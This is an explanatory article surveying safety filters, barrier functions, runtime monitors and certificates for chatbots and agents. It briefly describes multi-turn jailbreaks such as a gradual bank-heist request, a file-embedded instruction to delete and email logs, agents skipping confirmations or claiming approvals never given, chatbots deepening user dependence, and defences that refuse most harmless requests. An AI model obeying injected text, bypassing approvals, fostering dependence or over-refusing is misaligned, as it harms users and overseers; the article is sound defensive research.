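| 0 | Instrumental use | Uses the chatbot for tasks without attributing an inner life to it |
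| 1 | Animating projection | Names it or asks it personal questions |
| 2 | Introjection | Gives it a consistent role and adapts to that role, for example by seeking its advice |
| 3 | Attention trap | Becomes attached and confides increasingly vulnerable things |
| 4 | Role displacement | Replaces human relationships with it and adjusts their view of reality around it |

Only stage 4 counts as harm. A simulated user moves up or down by at most one stage per turn, so a user who starts at stage 0 needs at least four turns to reach stage 4.

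The AI chooses a type of reply, and a language model writes the words. Each type has a *pressure*, which is positive if the reply deepens the relationship and negative if it loosens it. Each additional unit of pressure multiplies the chance of moving up a stage by the same factor. Picano and Niyato set this chance at 0.06 after a reply that sticks to the task and 7.4 times that after one that reinforces companionship. These replies are two units apart, so each unit multiplies the chance by about 2.7. The last column of the table follows from these numbers, before any adjustment for how susceptible the user is.

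| Type of reply | Pressure | Usefulness | Chance of moving up a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce companionship | +2 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Validate the user | +1 | 0.80 | 16% |
| Stay on task | 0 | 0.60 | 6% |
| Challenge the user's claims | −1 | 0.45 | 2.2% |
| Redirect to other people | −2 | 0.25 | 0.8% |

The usefulness scores are based on the assumption that the replies users like best help them most. This builds a conflict between usefulness and safety into the model. For someone who wants help with a tax form, staying on task would probably be more useful than offering companionship.

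### Planning with a hidden stage

The AI cannot see the user's stage, so it keeps a belief state. To update it, the AI first applies the transition probabilities for its last reply, then gives more weight to the stages where the cues in the user's new message are common.

In the three-state example, again with invented numbers, there is a 20% chance that a user who starts in ordinary use is in reliance after the AI agrees with them once. The user then writes something vulnerable. If 60% of messages from users in reliance are vulnerable, compared with 20% from users in ordinary use, the chance of reliance rises to 0.2 × 0.6/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 43%. If the figure for ordinary use is 40% instead, the chance rises only to 27%. Redirecting for the next three turns would carry a 4.4% risk of harm under the first assumption and 3.0% under the second.

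To allow for such disagreements, each of Picano and Niyato's three candidate models of the user has its own interpretation of the cues and its own transition probabilities, and therefore its own belief state. The AI considers *plans*, which specify the types of its next two replies, and assumes that it will redirect from then until the eighth turn. For each plan, a program calculates the probability under each candidate model that the user avoids stage 4 for all eight turns. The plan's safety value is the lowest of these three probabilities, and the plan is *admissible* if this value is at least 90%.

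A reply is admissible if at least one admissible plan starts with it. This certifies that a partial plan can still be completed safely whatever the user writes later, because the AI could carry out the rest of the plan without reading another message.

With five types of reply there are only 25 two-turn plans, so a program can check them all in advance. There are 78,125 seven-turn plans, and storing their safety for every stage and candidate model would take more than a million entries. A cheaper test completes each partial plan in just one way, by redirecting on every remaining turn. If this completion is safe enough, the partial plan passes. If it isn't, some other completion might still be safe, unless the model satisfies two *monotonicity* assumptions:

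1. Redirecting is the most protective reply. From any stage, no other reply gives the user a lower chance of being at or above a given stage on the next turn.
2. A higher stage is never an advantage. When the AI redirects, the chance that the user will be at or above a given stage on the next turn never falls as the current stage rises.

Under the second assumption, a user at a higher stage is never more likely to stay safe while the AI keeps redirecting. The first assumption then implies that replacing the last reply that isn't a redirection with a redirection can't reduce safety. Repeating this replacement backwards through the plan shows that no completion is safer than redirecting throughout, so it is enough to check that one completion. The three-state example satisfies both assumptions, which is why always redirecting gave the lowest risk there.

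Real people may violate either assumption. A lonely user who feels rejected when a chatbot suggests talking to someone else might cling to the chatbot more, which would break the first. Someone at stage 3 who has become alarmed by their own attachment might pull back more readily than someone at stage 2 who sees no problem, which would break the second. The test that needs less computation could then reject a partial plan that has a safe completion. A more dangerous error could occur if redirection backfired on real users while all three candidate models treated it as protective. Every certificate relies on redirection for its later turns, so the AI could then approve unsafe plans.

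### Admissible replies can add up to too much risk

The certificate guarantees that a safe continuation exists, but the AI makes a new plan every turn and may never follow that continuation. In the three-state example, suppose the AI can see the user's state and the limit is a 2% risk over three turns. Starting from ordinary use, agreeing once and then redirecting twice has a risk of 1.75%, so agreeing is admissible. If the user is still in ordinary use on the next turn, agreeing is admissible again by the same calculation. In reliance, no reply meets the limit, so the AI redirects as an emergency measure. An AI that agrees whenever agreeing is admissible has a three-turn risk of 2.35%, which is above the limit even though every agreement passed the test.

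Picano and Niyato reduce this problem by changing how the AI chooses among admissible replies. For each reply, the AI considers the possible futures that start with it and discards those that reach stage 4 or come from inadmissible plans. It weights each remaining future by its probability times e^U, where U is the total usefulness of the planned replies. It then picks the reply whose futures have the largest combined weight, instead of the most useful reply.

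Suppose, for instance, that after reinforcing companionship only the three most cautious replies would be admissible, while after validating the user all five would be. If we ignore differences in the probability of staying safe, the combined weights are:

- Reinforce companionship: e^1.00 × (e^0.60 + e^0.45 + e^0.25) = 12.7
- Validate the user: e^0.80 × (e^1.00 + e^0.80 + e^0.60 + e^0.45 + e^0.25) = 21.4

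The AI therefore validates the user, although reinforcing companionship is also admissible and has a higher usefulness score. This choice tends to keep the user further from harm, but the certificate still does not bound the risk of the whole policy.

Picano and Niyato estimate these weights with a *generative flow network*, a neural network trained to produce each option in proportion to its weight. Because there are only 25 plans, they also add up the weights directly to check the network. The admissibility test removes unsafe plans before the network chooses, so a badly trained network could make the replies less useful but could not choose a plan that failed the test.

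### Results against simpler methods

The simulations consist of 60 conversations of 30 turns for each of three user profiles, which have low, medium and high susceptibility. Always giving the most useful reply led to harm in every conversation. A policy that validated the user in 70% of its replies, meant to imitate existing chatbots, led to harm in 69% of conversations.

Picano and Niyato give a figure of 20% for their own method, but their reported percentage reductions imply 18% or 19%. With 180 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 20% is about 15% to 26%.

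When Picano and Niyato compared policies at equal usefulness, two simpler methods did nearly as well as theirs. The first is a filter that blocks a reply only if it might lead to stage 4 on the next turn. It lets the relationship develop freely up to stage 3, then depends on recognising that stage, so every failure to recognise it can lead to harm. The second applies the same admissibility test as the full method but always picks the most useful admissible reply. Picano and Niyato do not claim that their method beats every alternative at every setting. Its main advantage is that a designer can choose the acceptable risk directly.

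The account of the two simpler methods is inconsistent. One passage describes the one-turn filter as the strongest competitor, but another reports substantially less harm from the method with the admissibility test. The simulations therefore give good evidence that some form of planning or filtering helps these simulated users, but weaker evidence about which form is best.

Methods that waited for warning signs did worse. One redirected the user only when the estimated stage was high, and by then the user was often one step from harm. The AI also went back to its most useful replies as soon as the estimate fell.

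When Picano and Niyato tightened the risk limit, harm fell quickly, and at first the AI lost little usefulness. Under very strict limits, usefulness collapsed because the AI gave almost only its most cautious replies, even to users at the earliest stages. On some turns no reply is admissible, so the AI redirects the user without any guarantee that the risk is within the limit.

The AI can also misjudge the user's stage, because single messages reveal little about it. A separate language model that read one message at a time identified the correct stage for 45% of messages, compared with 20% by chance, and came within one stage for 83%. An error of one stage can still matter, because the boundary between safety and harm lies between stages 3 and 4.

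### Where the model's numbers come from

Picano and Niyato describe their simulation as calibrated on published statistics about real conversations. This is true of only some of its numbers:

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of reinforcing companionship on the chance of moving up, compared with staying on task | × 7.4 | Chat logs, from Moore and colleagues |
| Recovery time when the AI stays on task | 8 turns | Chat logs, from Mehta and colleagues |
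| Validating replies by the imitation of existing chatbots | 70% | Chat logs, from Moore and colleagues |
| Chance of moving up when the AI stays on task | 0.06 | Assumed, because no published estimate exists |
| Pressures, usefulness scores and susceptibility | Various | Chosen for the simulation |
| How often each cue appears at each stage | Various | 1,500 messages written by a language model |

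Picano and Niyato use the factor of 7.4 for the effect of a chatbot's reply on the user, but Moore and colleagues calculated it for the reverse, chatbots' responses to users' romantic interest. The figure is also an odds ratio. Applying it to the odds would raise a 6% chance to 32%, instead of the 44% that comes from multiplying the probability.

Mehta and colleagues estimated that a chatbot's influence multiplies the odds of user delusion one turn later by about 1.7, which would raise a 6% chance to only 10%. This estimate is for delusion, not attachment, so it may not be right here either, but the choice of per-turn chance greatly affects the result. If we ignore recovery, eight replies in a row that reinforce companionship take a user from stage 0 to stage 4 with probability 51% if the chance of advancing a stage is 44% per turn, and 0.5% if it is 10%.

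The eight-turn recovery time also rests on a misreading. In an earlier version of Mehta and colleagues' paper, the chatbot's accumulated influence on the user stayed correlated with its past values for eight messages (nine in the current version). This correlation describes conversations in which new delusional messages keep renewing the influence. In both versions, the influence of a single message halves in about 0.8 of a turn, so only about 0.1% remains after eight turns. Neither the correlation nor the half-life measures how quickly a person becomes less attached to a chatbot.

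The 70% validation rate comes from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them, and 81% of their conversations were with the older GPT-4o. The 69% harm rate for the imitation of existing chatbots is therefore not an estimate for typical users or for current systems.

The cues depend on synthetic messages, which a language model wrote from the definition of a stage and a description of a user. The simulation can therefore test whether the AI recognises attachment as a language model portrays it, but not whether it would recognise attachment in real people. Picano and Niyato allow for some of this uncertainty by using a different language model to read the cues for each of the three candidate user models. They also generated the test users separately and used a fourth language model to read their cues. This makes the test harder, but the formal guarantee does not apply to the test users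 because it requires the true user model to be one of the three candidates.

The assumed chance of 0.06 has a large effect because a user has to move up four times to reach harm. The next table gives the probability of reaching stage 4 from stage 0 if the AI always stays on task and the user never moves back down. The probabilities in the full model would be lower because its users can recover.

| Chance of moving up per turn | Harm within 8 turns | Harm within 30 turns |
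|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.07% | 10% |
| 0.12 | 1.0% | 49% |

Doubling the assumed chance multiplies the eight-turn risk by 13. Extending the conversation from eight turns to 30 has an even larger effect. The certificate covers only eight turns, so a simulated harm rate of about 20% over 30 turns does not contradict its 10% limit. Even if the AI kept the risk to 10% in every successive stretch of eight turns, up to 34% of users could come to harm within 32 turns. Keeping the 32-turn total below 10% would require a limit of about 2.6% for each stretch.

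## Filters that replace an AI's output before it causes harm

A *safety filter* lets an ordinary chatbot choose its replies and changes a reply only if it could make harm unavoidable, whereas Picano and Niyato's method chooses every reply. Bajcsy and Fisac propose such filters because an AI that always followed its safest policy would be too cautious to be useful.

A filter has three parts:

- The *fallback policy* tries only to avoid failure and ignores how useful its replies are.
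- The *safety monitor* checks whether the fallback policy could still avoid failure after a proposed reply. It gives a number Δ(z, a) for reply a in state z, and the reply passes if this number is zero or more.
- The *intervention rule* sends a reply that passes. It replaces one that fails with another that passes, such as the fallback policy's own reply.

In the popcorn conversation, the filter can allow "Pour the kernels into a bowl", because the chatbot can still bring up the bowl's material before the child uses the microwave. It replaces "Cover it and microwave it", because the child might microwave a metal bowl before the chatbot can say more. The filter therefore intervenes at the last point where it can still prevent harm.

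According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters intervene either fully or not at all. Bajcsy and Fisac also suggest looking for the smallest change that makes a reply safe. Here, the filter could keep the chatbot's instruction and add "if the bowl is microwave-safe".

### The filter theorem

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem guarantees that the AI's internal state never enters the inferred failure set if three conditions hold:

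1. At the start, the fallback policy's own reply passes the monitor.
2. The user always acts within the behavioural assumption.
3. The monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy would succeed.

The theorem places no conditions on the chatbot that proposes the replies, so the guarantee holds even for a badly trained or malicious one.

The proof is by induction. A state is *recoverable* if the AI could avoid failure by switching to the fallback policy now and continuing to use it, for any user behavior the assumption allows.

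1. The starting state is recoverable, because the fallback policy's reply passes there.
2. In any recoverable state, at least one reply passes, namely the fallback policy's own. The intervention rule therefore always has something to send.
3. Whichever reply the filter sends has passed the monitor, so every allowed user action leads to another recoverable state.
4. The same argument applies on the next turn, and on every turn after that. No recoverable state is in the failure set, so the system never enters it.

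The filter works even with a poor fallback policy, but it intervenes more often because fewer states are recoverable. The least restrictive filter uses the best safety policy from the worst-case game as its fallback, which makes every state in the safe set recoverable.

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using their value function as the monitor, but it averages over possible observations, so it can approve an unsafe instruction, as it did for the unknown bowl. Step 3 must hold in every case, so the proof requires the worst-case version of the function.

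The guarantee also covers only the inferred failure set, so it does not extend to hazards that the AI never considers.

In the three-state example, suppose that the AI can see the user's state and, as before, that redirecting a user in reliance never leads directly to harm. If the fallback policy is to redirect and the chatbot always proposes agreeing, the filter lets it agree in ordinary use but makes it redirect when the user is in reliance.

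If the assumption is false and the original probabilities hold, the filtered chatbot has the three-turn risk of 2.35% calculated earlier. In longer conversations, harm occurs after an average of 65 turns with the filter, 12.5 without it, and 200 if the AI always redirects. The filter does worse than constant redirection because its monitor classifies reliance as safe and so does nothing to keep users from becoming reliant.

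### Training a filter on consequences

Pandya and colleagues built a filter called ReGuard by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on what happened in a simulator after each action. Most filters for language models learn from labels that describe the text instead. ReGuard's training uses the discounted equation from the section on worst-case behaviour. For driving, the team added a target at the far end of the track, so that the car also had to get somewhere:

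Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) min{ℓ_T, ℓ_F} + γ min{ℓ_F, max{ℓ_T, best Q in the next state}}

ℓ_F is the distance from failure after the action, and ℓ_T is positive once the car has reached the target. With γ close to 1, the first term has little effect. Suppose the car is 2 units from the nearest obstacle (ℓ_F = 2) and 3 units short of the target (ℓ_T = −3), and the best value in the next state is 1. The action's value is min{2, max{−3, 1}} = 1, so the car can still reach the target without a collision. If the best next value is −1, the action's value is also −1, even though the car hasn't hit anything.

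The simulated car moves at a constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step, the model reads a description of the car's position and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. In the first test, each policy steered throughout:

| Who steers | Reached the target | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that sees the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
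| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Newer general-purpose models may do better than the two in the table. The model trained on safety judgements did badly because the judgements were poor. When Pandya and colleagues based the judgements on the policy that sees the true state, a model trained the same way reached the target 81.9% of the time.

ReGuard still failed in almost a fifth of drives. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, since even the policy with access to the true state failed in 13.2%. But the monitor also overestimates ReGuard's ability to recover. This violates the theorem's third condition, so the filter can let the car enter a state from which the fallback cannot save it. GPT-5 made the opposite error, approving only 2% of the actions from which its recovery would succeed, though it rejected 92% of those from which it would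 fail.

### When refusing is unsafe

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for three Llama models of different sizes. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, which they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. LlamaGuard has no recovery policy, so it stopped when it detected danger.

The LlamaGuard version had the lowest failure rate, but only because its refusals ended the simulation before the car crashed. A real car travelling at speed would keep moving after a refusal. Cars with this filter reached the target no more often than cars without a filter. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

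Giving LlamaGuard a good recovery policy did not help much, because its monitor checked only one step ahead. By the time the next action would cause a crash, it was often too late to steer away. A monitor and a fallback policy must be matched, because the monitor has to predict whether that particular fallback will work.

Refusal can fail in conversation too. Suppose the child has already put a metal bowl in the microwave and asks how long to heat it. "I can't help with that" is harmless in itself, but it leaves the bowl in the microwave, and the child may guess a time. A safer reply tells the child to take the bowl out if it is metal. If a filter's fallback policy is to refuse, the theorem covers it only in states where refusing keeps the user safe. Morrin and colleagues' concern about sudden disengagement is a reason to doubt that refusing always keeps users in crisis safe.

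### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, an AI had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. This requires planning, because removing a cheap item leaves one fewer removal for expensive ones. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B didn't take this into account and still had expensive items in the cart after its five removals.

ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts. The three smaller Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few for a precise comparison. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for ReGuard's success rate would run from about 47% to almost 100%. The test also didn't include a user who could add something to the cart or change the budget.

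In the driver-advice experiment, the AI had to act by advising a driver played by another language model. The AI's prompt included the correct steering action and indicated when the driver would follow only advice that sounded urgent.

| Adviser | Ordinary driver: failed | Driver who needs urgency: failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 67.8% |
| ReGuard, only when its monitor objects | 25.4% | 57.1% |
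| Llama-3.2-1B before safety training, at every step | 16.6% | 56.7% |
| ReGuard, at every step | 15.1% | 46.5% |

With the ordinary driver, safety training lowered the failure rate by only 1.5 percentage points when the adviser spoke at every step, so most of the improvement over having no adviser probably came from access to the correct action. Training helped more with the driver who needed urgency, but almost half of those drives still failed.

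ReGuard did worse as a filter than as a constant adviser, even though it intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the other. The monitor may have overestimated safety and intervened too late. The filter could check the action the driver intended to take, which a chatbot can rarely do with its user. In the popcorn conversation, the chatbot has no information about what the child has done until the child types "Done".

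Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably detects whether an action led to harm. This is easy for a collision or an overspent budget, but no comparable test exists for whether a conversation has made someone dependent.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* offers another way to build a filter. It gives each state a score b, which is zero or more if the state is safe, and limits how fast the score may fall:

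b(next) ≥ (1 − α) b(now)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a score of 1 can fall to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, but never below zero. If the score is already negative, the same rule requires it to rise, so a score of −1 must reach at least −0.9 on the next step.

The guarantee requires that some available action always satisfies the rule. For a car approaching a wall, distance to the wall is a bad barrier function because it is still positive when the car can no longer stop in time. Distance to the wall minus braking distance is better because it reaches zero while the car can still stop. A classifier that separates safe states from unsafe ones does not automatically ensure that an action satisfying the rule is always available.

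*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) applies barrier functions to conversations. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. In one of the paper's examples, a user who wants instructions for robbing a bank starts by asking about heist films and gradually moves towards planning a heist.

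The state is a set of 768 numbers that summarise the dialogue, and a neural network updates them after each user message. A second network predicts how a judge would score the reply to the next message. Its output h is the probability of an unsafe score minus the probability of the most likely safe score, so a negative h here means the reply is predicted to be safe. The filter blocks the message if h + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin the designer chooses.

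Hu and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety if no plausible message can push h + η to zero or above, either now or after the next change of state. In practice, nobody can check every plausible message, so the filter checks only the one that arrives. They connect this check to the theorem by assuming that the attack messages in their data are the worst possible ones. Without that assumption, the guarantee doesn't cover the filter, which is then just a classifier that uses the conversation history.

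This filter also reverses the roles in Bajcsy and Fisac's model by blocking the user's message rather than changing the AI's reply. Their filter has to allow for whatever the user does.

The filter greatly reduced successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, but a stricter allowance came at a cost:

| | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack succeeds | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Crescendo succeeds | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
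| Opposite-day succeeds | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% |

The first three rows are different methods of spreading a harmful request over several messages. Accuracy fell because the stricter filter blocked many harmless questions that had no earlier conversation. The heist example shows how little separates the two settings. The request for a plan scored 0.0002, and an acceptable question about a film scene scored −0.0009. With η = 0.001, the filter would block both.

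The filter also protects unevenly against other attacks. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested it against seven methods. The average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 50.6%, but the rates for individual methods ranged from 7.5% to 87.4%.

*One Turn Too Late* (2026) applies the check to the AI's proposed reply. It looks for the earliest turn at which that reply, together with the earlier ones, would give the user enough information to do something harmful. This can catch a reply that is harmless alone but supplies the last information the user needs.

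### Steering the model's hidden states

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes BarrierSteer, a method that acts while a language model is writing. The model computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for each word or part of a word. BarrierSteer scores the hidden state at one layer and corrects it if the score is negative.

Let u₀ be the change in the hidden state since the previous word. BarrierSteer replaces it with the closest change u that satisfies:

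∇b · u + αb ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Suppose the hidden state is a single number equal to the score, and it moves from −0.2 to −0.3. If α is 0.01, BarrierSteer replaces the change of −0.1 with one of +0.003. The new state is −0.197, which is better than −0.2 but still unsafe. A single correction therefore may not return the model to the safe set, and the model may write something harmful before later corrections return it there.

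Calculating the correction on Qwen2-1.5B took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected word or part of a word, compared with at least 140 milliseconds for the closest earlier method.

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on new harmful requests, using nine attack methods that had also produced its training data. They then tested it against an *adaptive* attack, which was not in the training data and searched for prompts that worked despite the defence.

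| Model | Nine familiar methods: before | After | Adaptive attack: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The near-zero rates for familiar methods therefore do not reliably predict what a determined attacker could achieve. On Gemma, the adaptive attack's results also varied widely between training runs.

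Most of the models' other abilities were largely unaffected, but Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. It fell about as much when Tran and colleagues made the steering strength, α, ten times smaller. Raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen to 3%, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 28% without BarrierSteer.

### Harmful text and harmed users

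Hu and colleagues trained their barrier function on GPT-4o's safety scores for each turn, and Tran and colleagues used a classifier that judged whether a whole reply was harmful. In both cases, the user is mainly an attacker trying to obtain dangerous text and any victim is someone outside the conversation, so neither barrier function represents harm to the user.

These filters would probably approve the popcorn instructions, because the text is harmless. They could also approve every reply in a conversation that moves a lonely user from ordinary use to reliance. The user would come to harm even though the score stayed on the safe side and the barrier condition held throughout.

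Better labels could partly fix this. The hidden states of a language model may already contain information about whether a user is lonely or becoming dependent, and a barrier function could learn to use it. But the labels would have to record what happened to users afterwards. A classifier can label millions of replies quickly, whereas outcomes take weeks or months to appear and serious harm is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 led to serious harm, researchers would have to follow up ten million conversations to collect 1,000 examples.

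Tran and colleagues label every word of a harmful reply "unsafe", which is tolerable when the reply is a few paragraphs long. If the same approach were applied to a year of conversations with someone who became dependent, it would label every part of the history unsafe, including the first request for a recipe.

Pandya and colleagues trained their filter on consequences, but for cars and shopping carts. A similar filter trained on simulated users would learn what harms those simulated users, who differ from real people in the ways Zhou and colleagues measured. It would also need a fallback policy that works on the person it is meant to protect.

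## Monitors that track the conversation and test the user model

A filter can prevent harm only if it detects danger in time and is based on correct assumptions about the user. A runtime monitor can help with both. It estimates from the conversation so far whether the safety property is at risk, and it checks whether the user's behavior still fits the user model. This check matters because a monitor with a wrong user model can calculate a low risk for someone who is in danger.

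### Tracking a hidden state

In the three-state example, a user who starts in ordinary use has a 0.2 chance of being in reliance after the AI agrees once. Suppose the user's next message asks the chatbot to make a personal decision for them. If this cue appears in 70% of messages from users in reliance and 20% of messages from users in ordinary use, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of reliance:

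0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.467

Only a user in reliance can come to harm on the next turn. The next-turn risk is therefore 0.467 × 0.20, or 9.3%, if the AI agrees again, and 0.467 × 0.05, or 2.3%, if it redirects. If the message had not contained the cue, the probability of reliance would have fallen to 0.086, and the two risks would be 1.7% and 0.4%.

The monitor repeats this calculation every turn. For example, if the AI redirects and the user does not come to harm, the probability of reliance is 29% before the next message arrives.

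If the monitor raises an alarm whenever agreeing would carry a next-turn risk above 5%, the cue alone would trigger it. This alarm would flag 70% of the users in reliance at that point, but 53% of the users it flagged would be in ordinary use. Next-turn risk also leaves out harm that takes more than one turn. For the user who sent the cue, three more agreeing replies would carry a 26% risk.

### ProbGuard

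Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that looks further ahead. They built it for AI agents that act in the world, such as a simulated household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended. It works in five steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is one abstract state.
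2. A program records the agent carrying out tasks and counts how often each state follows each other state. In one example, the stove goes from off to on with probability 31/184, or about 17%.
3. The program adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that a transition missing from the recordings still has a small probability. The result is a Markov chain.
4. A model checker calculates, for each state, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.
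5. During a live run, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a probability of 0.86 triggers an intervention.

The monitor can intervene by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt. The team tested both on household tasks, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

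| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at the strictest threshold led to almost as many completed tasks as stopping it at the loosest threshold, and half as many unsafe outcomes. A warning lets the agent correct its plan instead of ending the task.

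In driving simulations, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. The shortest warning would be useless, because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to run. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

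The team learned each chain from only 30 recordings. By their analysis, a formal guarantee would need 185 to 1,016 recordings for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. The guarantee would cover errors in estimating the probabilities, but not a poor choice of facts in the first step.

This method would need two changes before it could monitor a chatbot's user. First, it would have to average over a belief state instead of reading the state directly from a simulator, as ProbGuard does. Second, the requirement would need a time limit. In the three-state example, harm is certain to occur eventually, so the probability of never reaching it is zero from the start and the alarm would sound on every turn.

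The chain also merges the agent's choices with the environment's responses. If the developer replaces the language model, the chain no longer describes the agent, and the team has to record new runs.

### Certificates that hold for any AI

Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by keeping the AI's choices separate. Their filter lists the permitted actions in each state, and their certificate gives an upper limit on the probability of harm for any AI that takes only those actions. They calculate this limit by backward recursion, assuming that the AI always picks the most dangerous permitted action.

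Suppose a filter for the three-state example can observe the user's state, and allows both replies in ordinary use but only redirection in reliance. The worst possible AI behind this filter agrees whenever the filter allows it, which gives the three-turn risk of 2.35% calculated earlier. This upper bound holds however the AI's language model works.

The probabilities are estimated from logs, so the certificate also has to allow for sampling error. Baheri and Wei use the worst set of probabilities that is close enough to the observed frequencies. If the logs contained 1,000 observations of each reply in each state, and the frequencies matched the table exactly, the certificate at 95% confidence would have to use a 10.6% chance of harm after redirecting a user in reliance, instead of 5%. The certified three-turn risk would be 6.1%.

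If an action has too few observations in some state, the method allows for any outcome the modeller considers possible. This matters for hazards that have never occurred. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei built several filters from the logs of an agent that never did anything dangerous. When a filter treated the observed frequencies as exact, it certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Their own filter blocked the unfamiliar actions that could lead to harm, which made up 4.2% of state-action pairs.

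Seven agents, six of them language models, ran behind this filter without any adjustment to it. In some episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete important logs and email them out. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of episodes without the filter, but none of the seven did so in 1,050 episodes with it. One model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because the filter blocked its premature attempts to change permissions, and the model then went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

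Besides the Markov assumption, the certificate requires that harm is permanent, that stopping is always possible and safe, and that the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever AI takes it. The last two requirements are reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file whoever gives the command, but much less reasonable for people. Stopping abruptly may hurt a user in crisis, as Morrin and colleagues warned. A user may also accept a trusted chatbot's suggestion to call a friend but resent the same suggestion from another chatbot. To keep the certificate valid, the modeller would have to include tone and trust in the actions or the state, and each addition would require more data.

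### People who approve actions

The file-system model does include a person, but only as a source of confirmations and as someone who takes over when the agent stops. Many models of AI agents treat people this way. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, give approvals a more precise role. Their control program represents each approval as a mark that an action uses up:

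unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − actions executed

The number of unused approvals cannot fall below zero, so if it starts at zero, every action needs its own approval. An "approved" flag would let an agent use one approval repeatedly. An approval can also carry a digital fingerprint of the approved file, which stops the agent from using the approval for a different file.

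The program cannot control what people decide, so it has to remain safe whichever way a decision goes. Gu and Zhu prove that the real system stays safe if four conditions hold:

- The program's initial record matches reality.
- The record continues to match reality after every action and event.
- The record classifies every unsafe situation as forbidden.
- No action or outside event bypasses the program.

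If the initial record contains an approval that nobody gave, the first condition fails, so the theorem, though still true, does not apply to the system. The formula then permits one more action than people have approved, and the program executes it without detecting a violation.

A false approval could also enter the record later. Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a language model's claim that someone approved an action is not evidence that they did. The evidence has to come through a channel the model cannot write to, and the approval has to be for the task in question.

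Ferrando also separates attempts from completed effects. If an agent requests an unapproved action and the monitor blocks it, the attempt has still happened. If the monitor's rule forbids such attempts, one blocked request violates it permanently, and a system enforcing the rule would reject every later request, including properly approved ones. Clearing the monitor's memory after each blocked attempt would avoid this but could erase a real approval or the withdrawal of one. The monitor therefore has to check each new request against the effects that have occurred.

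None of this helps if a person really does approve something harmful, a case that Gu and Zhu exclude from their guarantee. A user-response model matters most in this case. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests may stop reading them, as Oberman's driver stopped checking directions. To represent this, the model would need states for the approver's attention and, for each state, a probability that they notice a harmful request.

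### Alarms with a limited error rate

A monitor can also work without a model of transitions. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a separate program scores the conversation after each turn, with lower scores meaning more danger. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using labelled conversations to keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit.

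Suppose the limit is 5% and there are 99 safe conversations for calibration. The method picks the highest threshold at which the number of false alarms, k, satisfies:

(k + 1)/(99 + 1) ≤ 0.05

At most four of the 99 may therefore trigger the alarm. The extra one in the numerator accounts for the next, unseen conversation. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version holds for all but a small chosen fraction of them, but it requires a lower threshold and usually more data.

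Limiting false alarms doesn't limit missed harm. In a dataset of conversations where people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, the monitors kept false alarms within the limit but caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. They caught nearly all unsafe replies in another dataset, which the scoring program had been trained specifically for. The method can limit missed detections instead, but then the false-alarm rate depends on how good the scores are.

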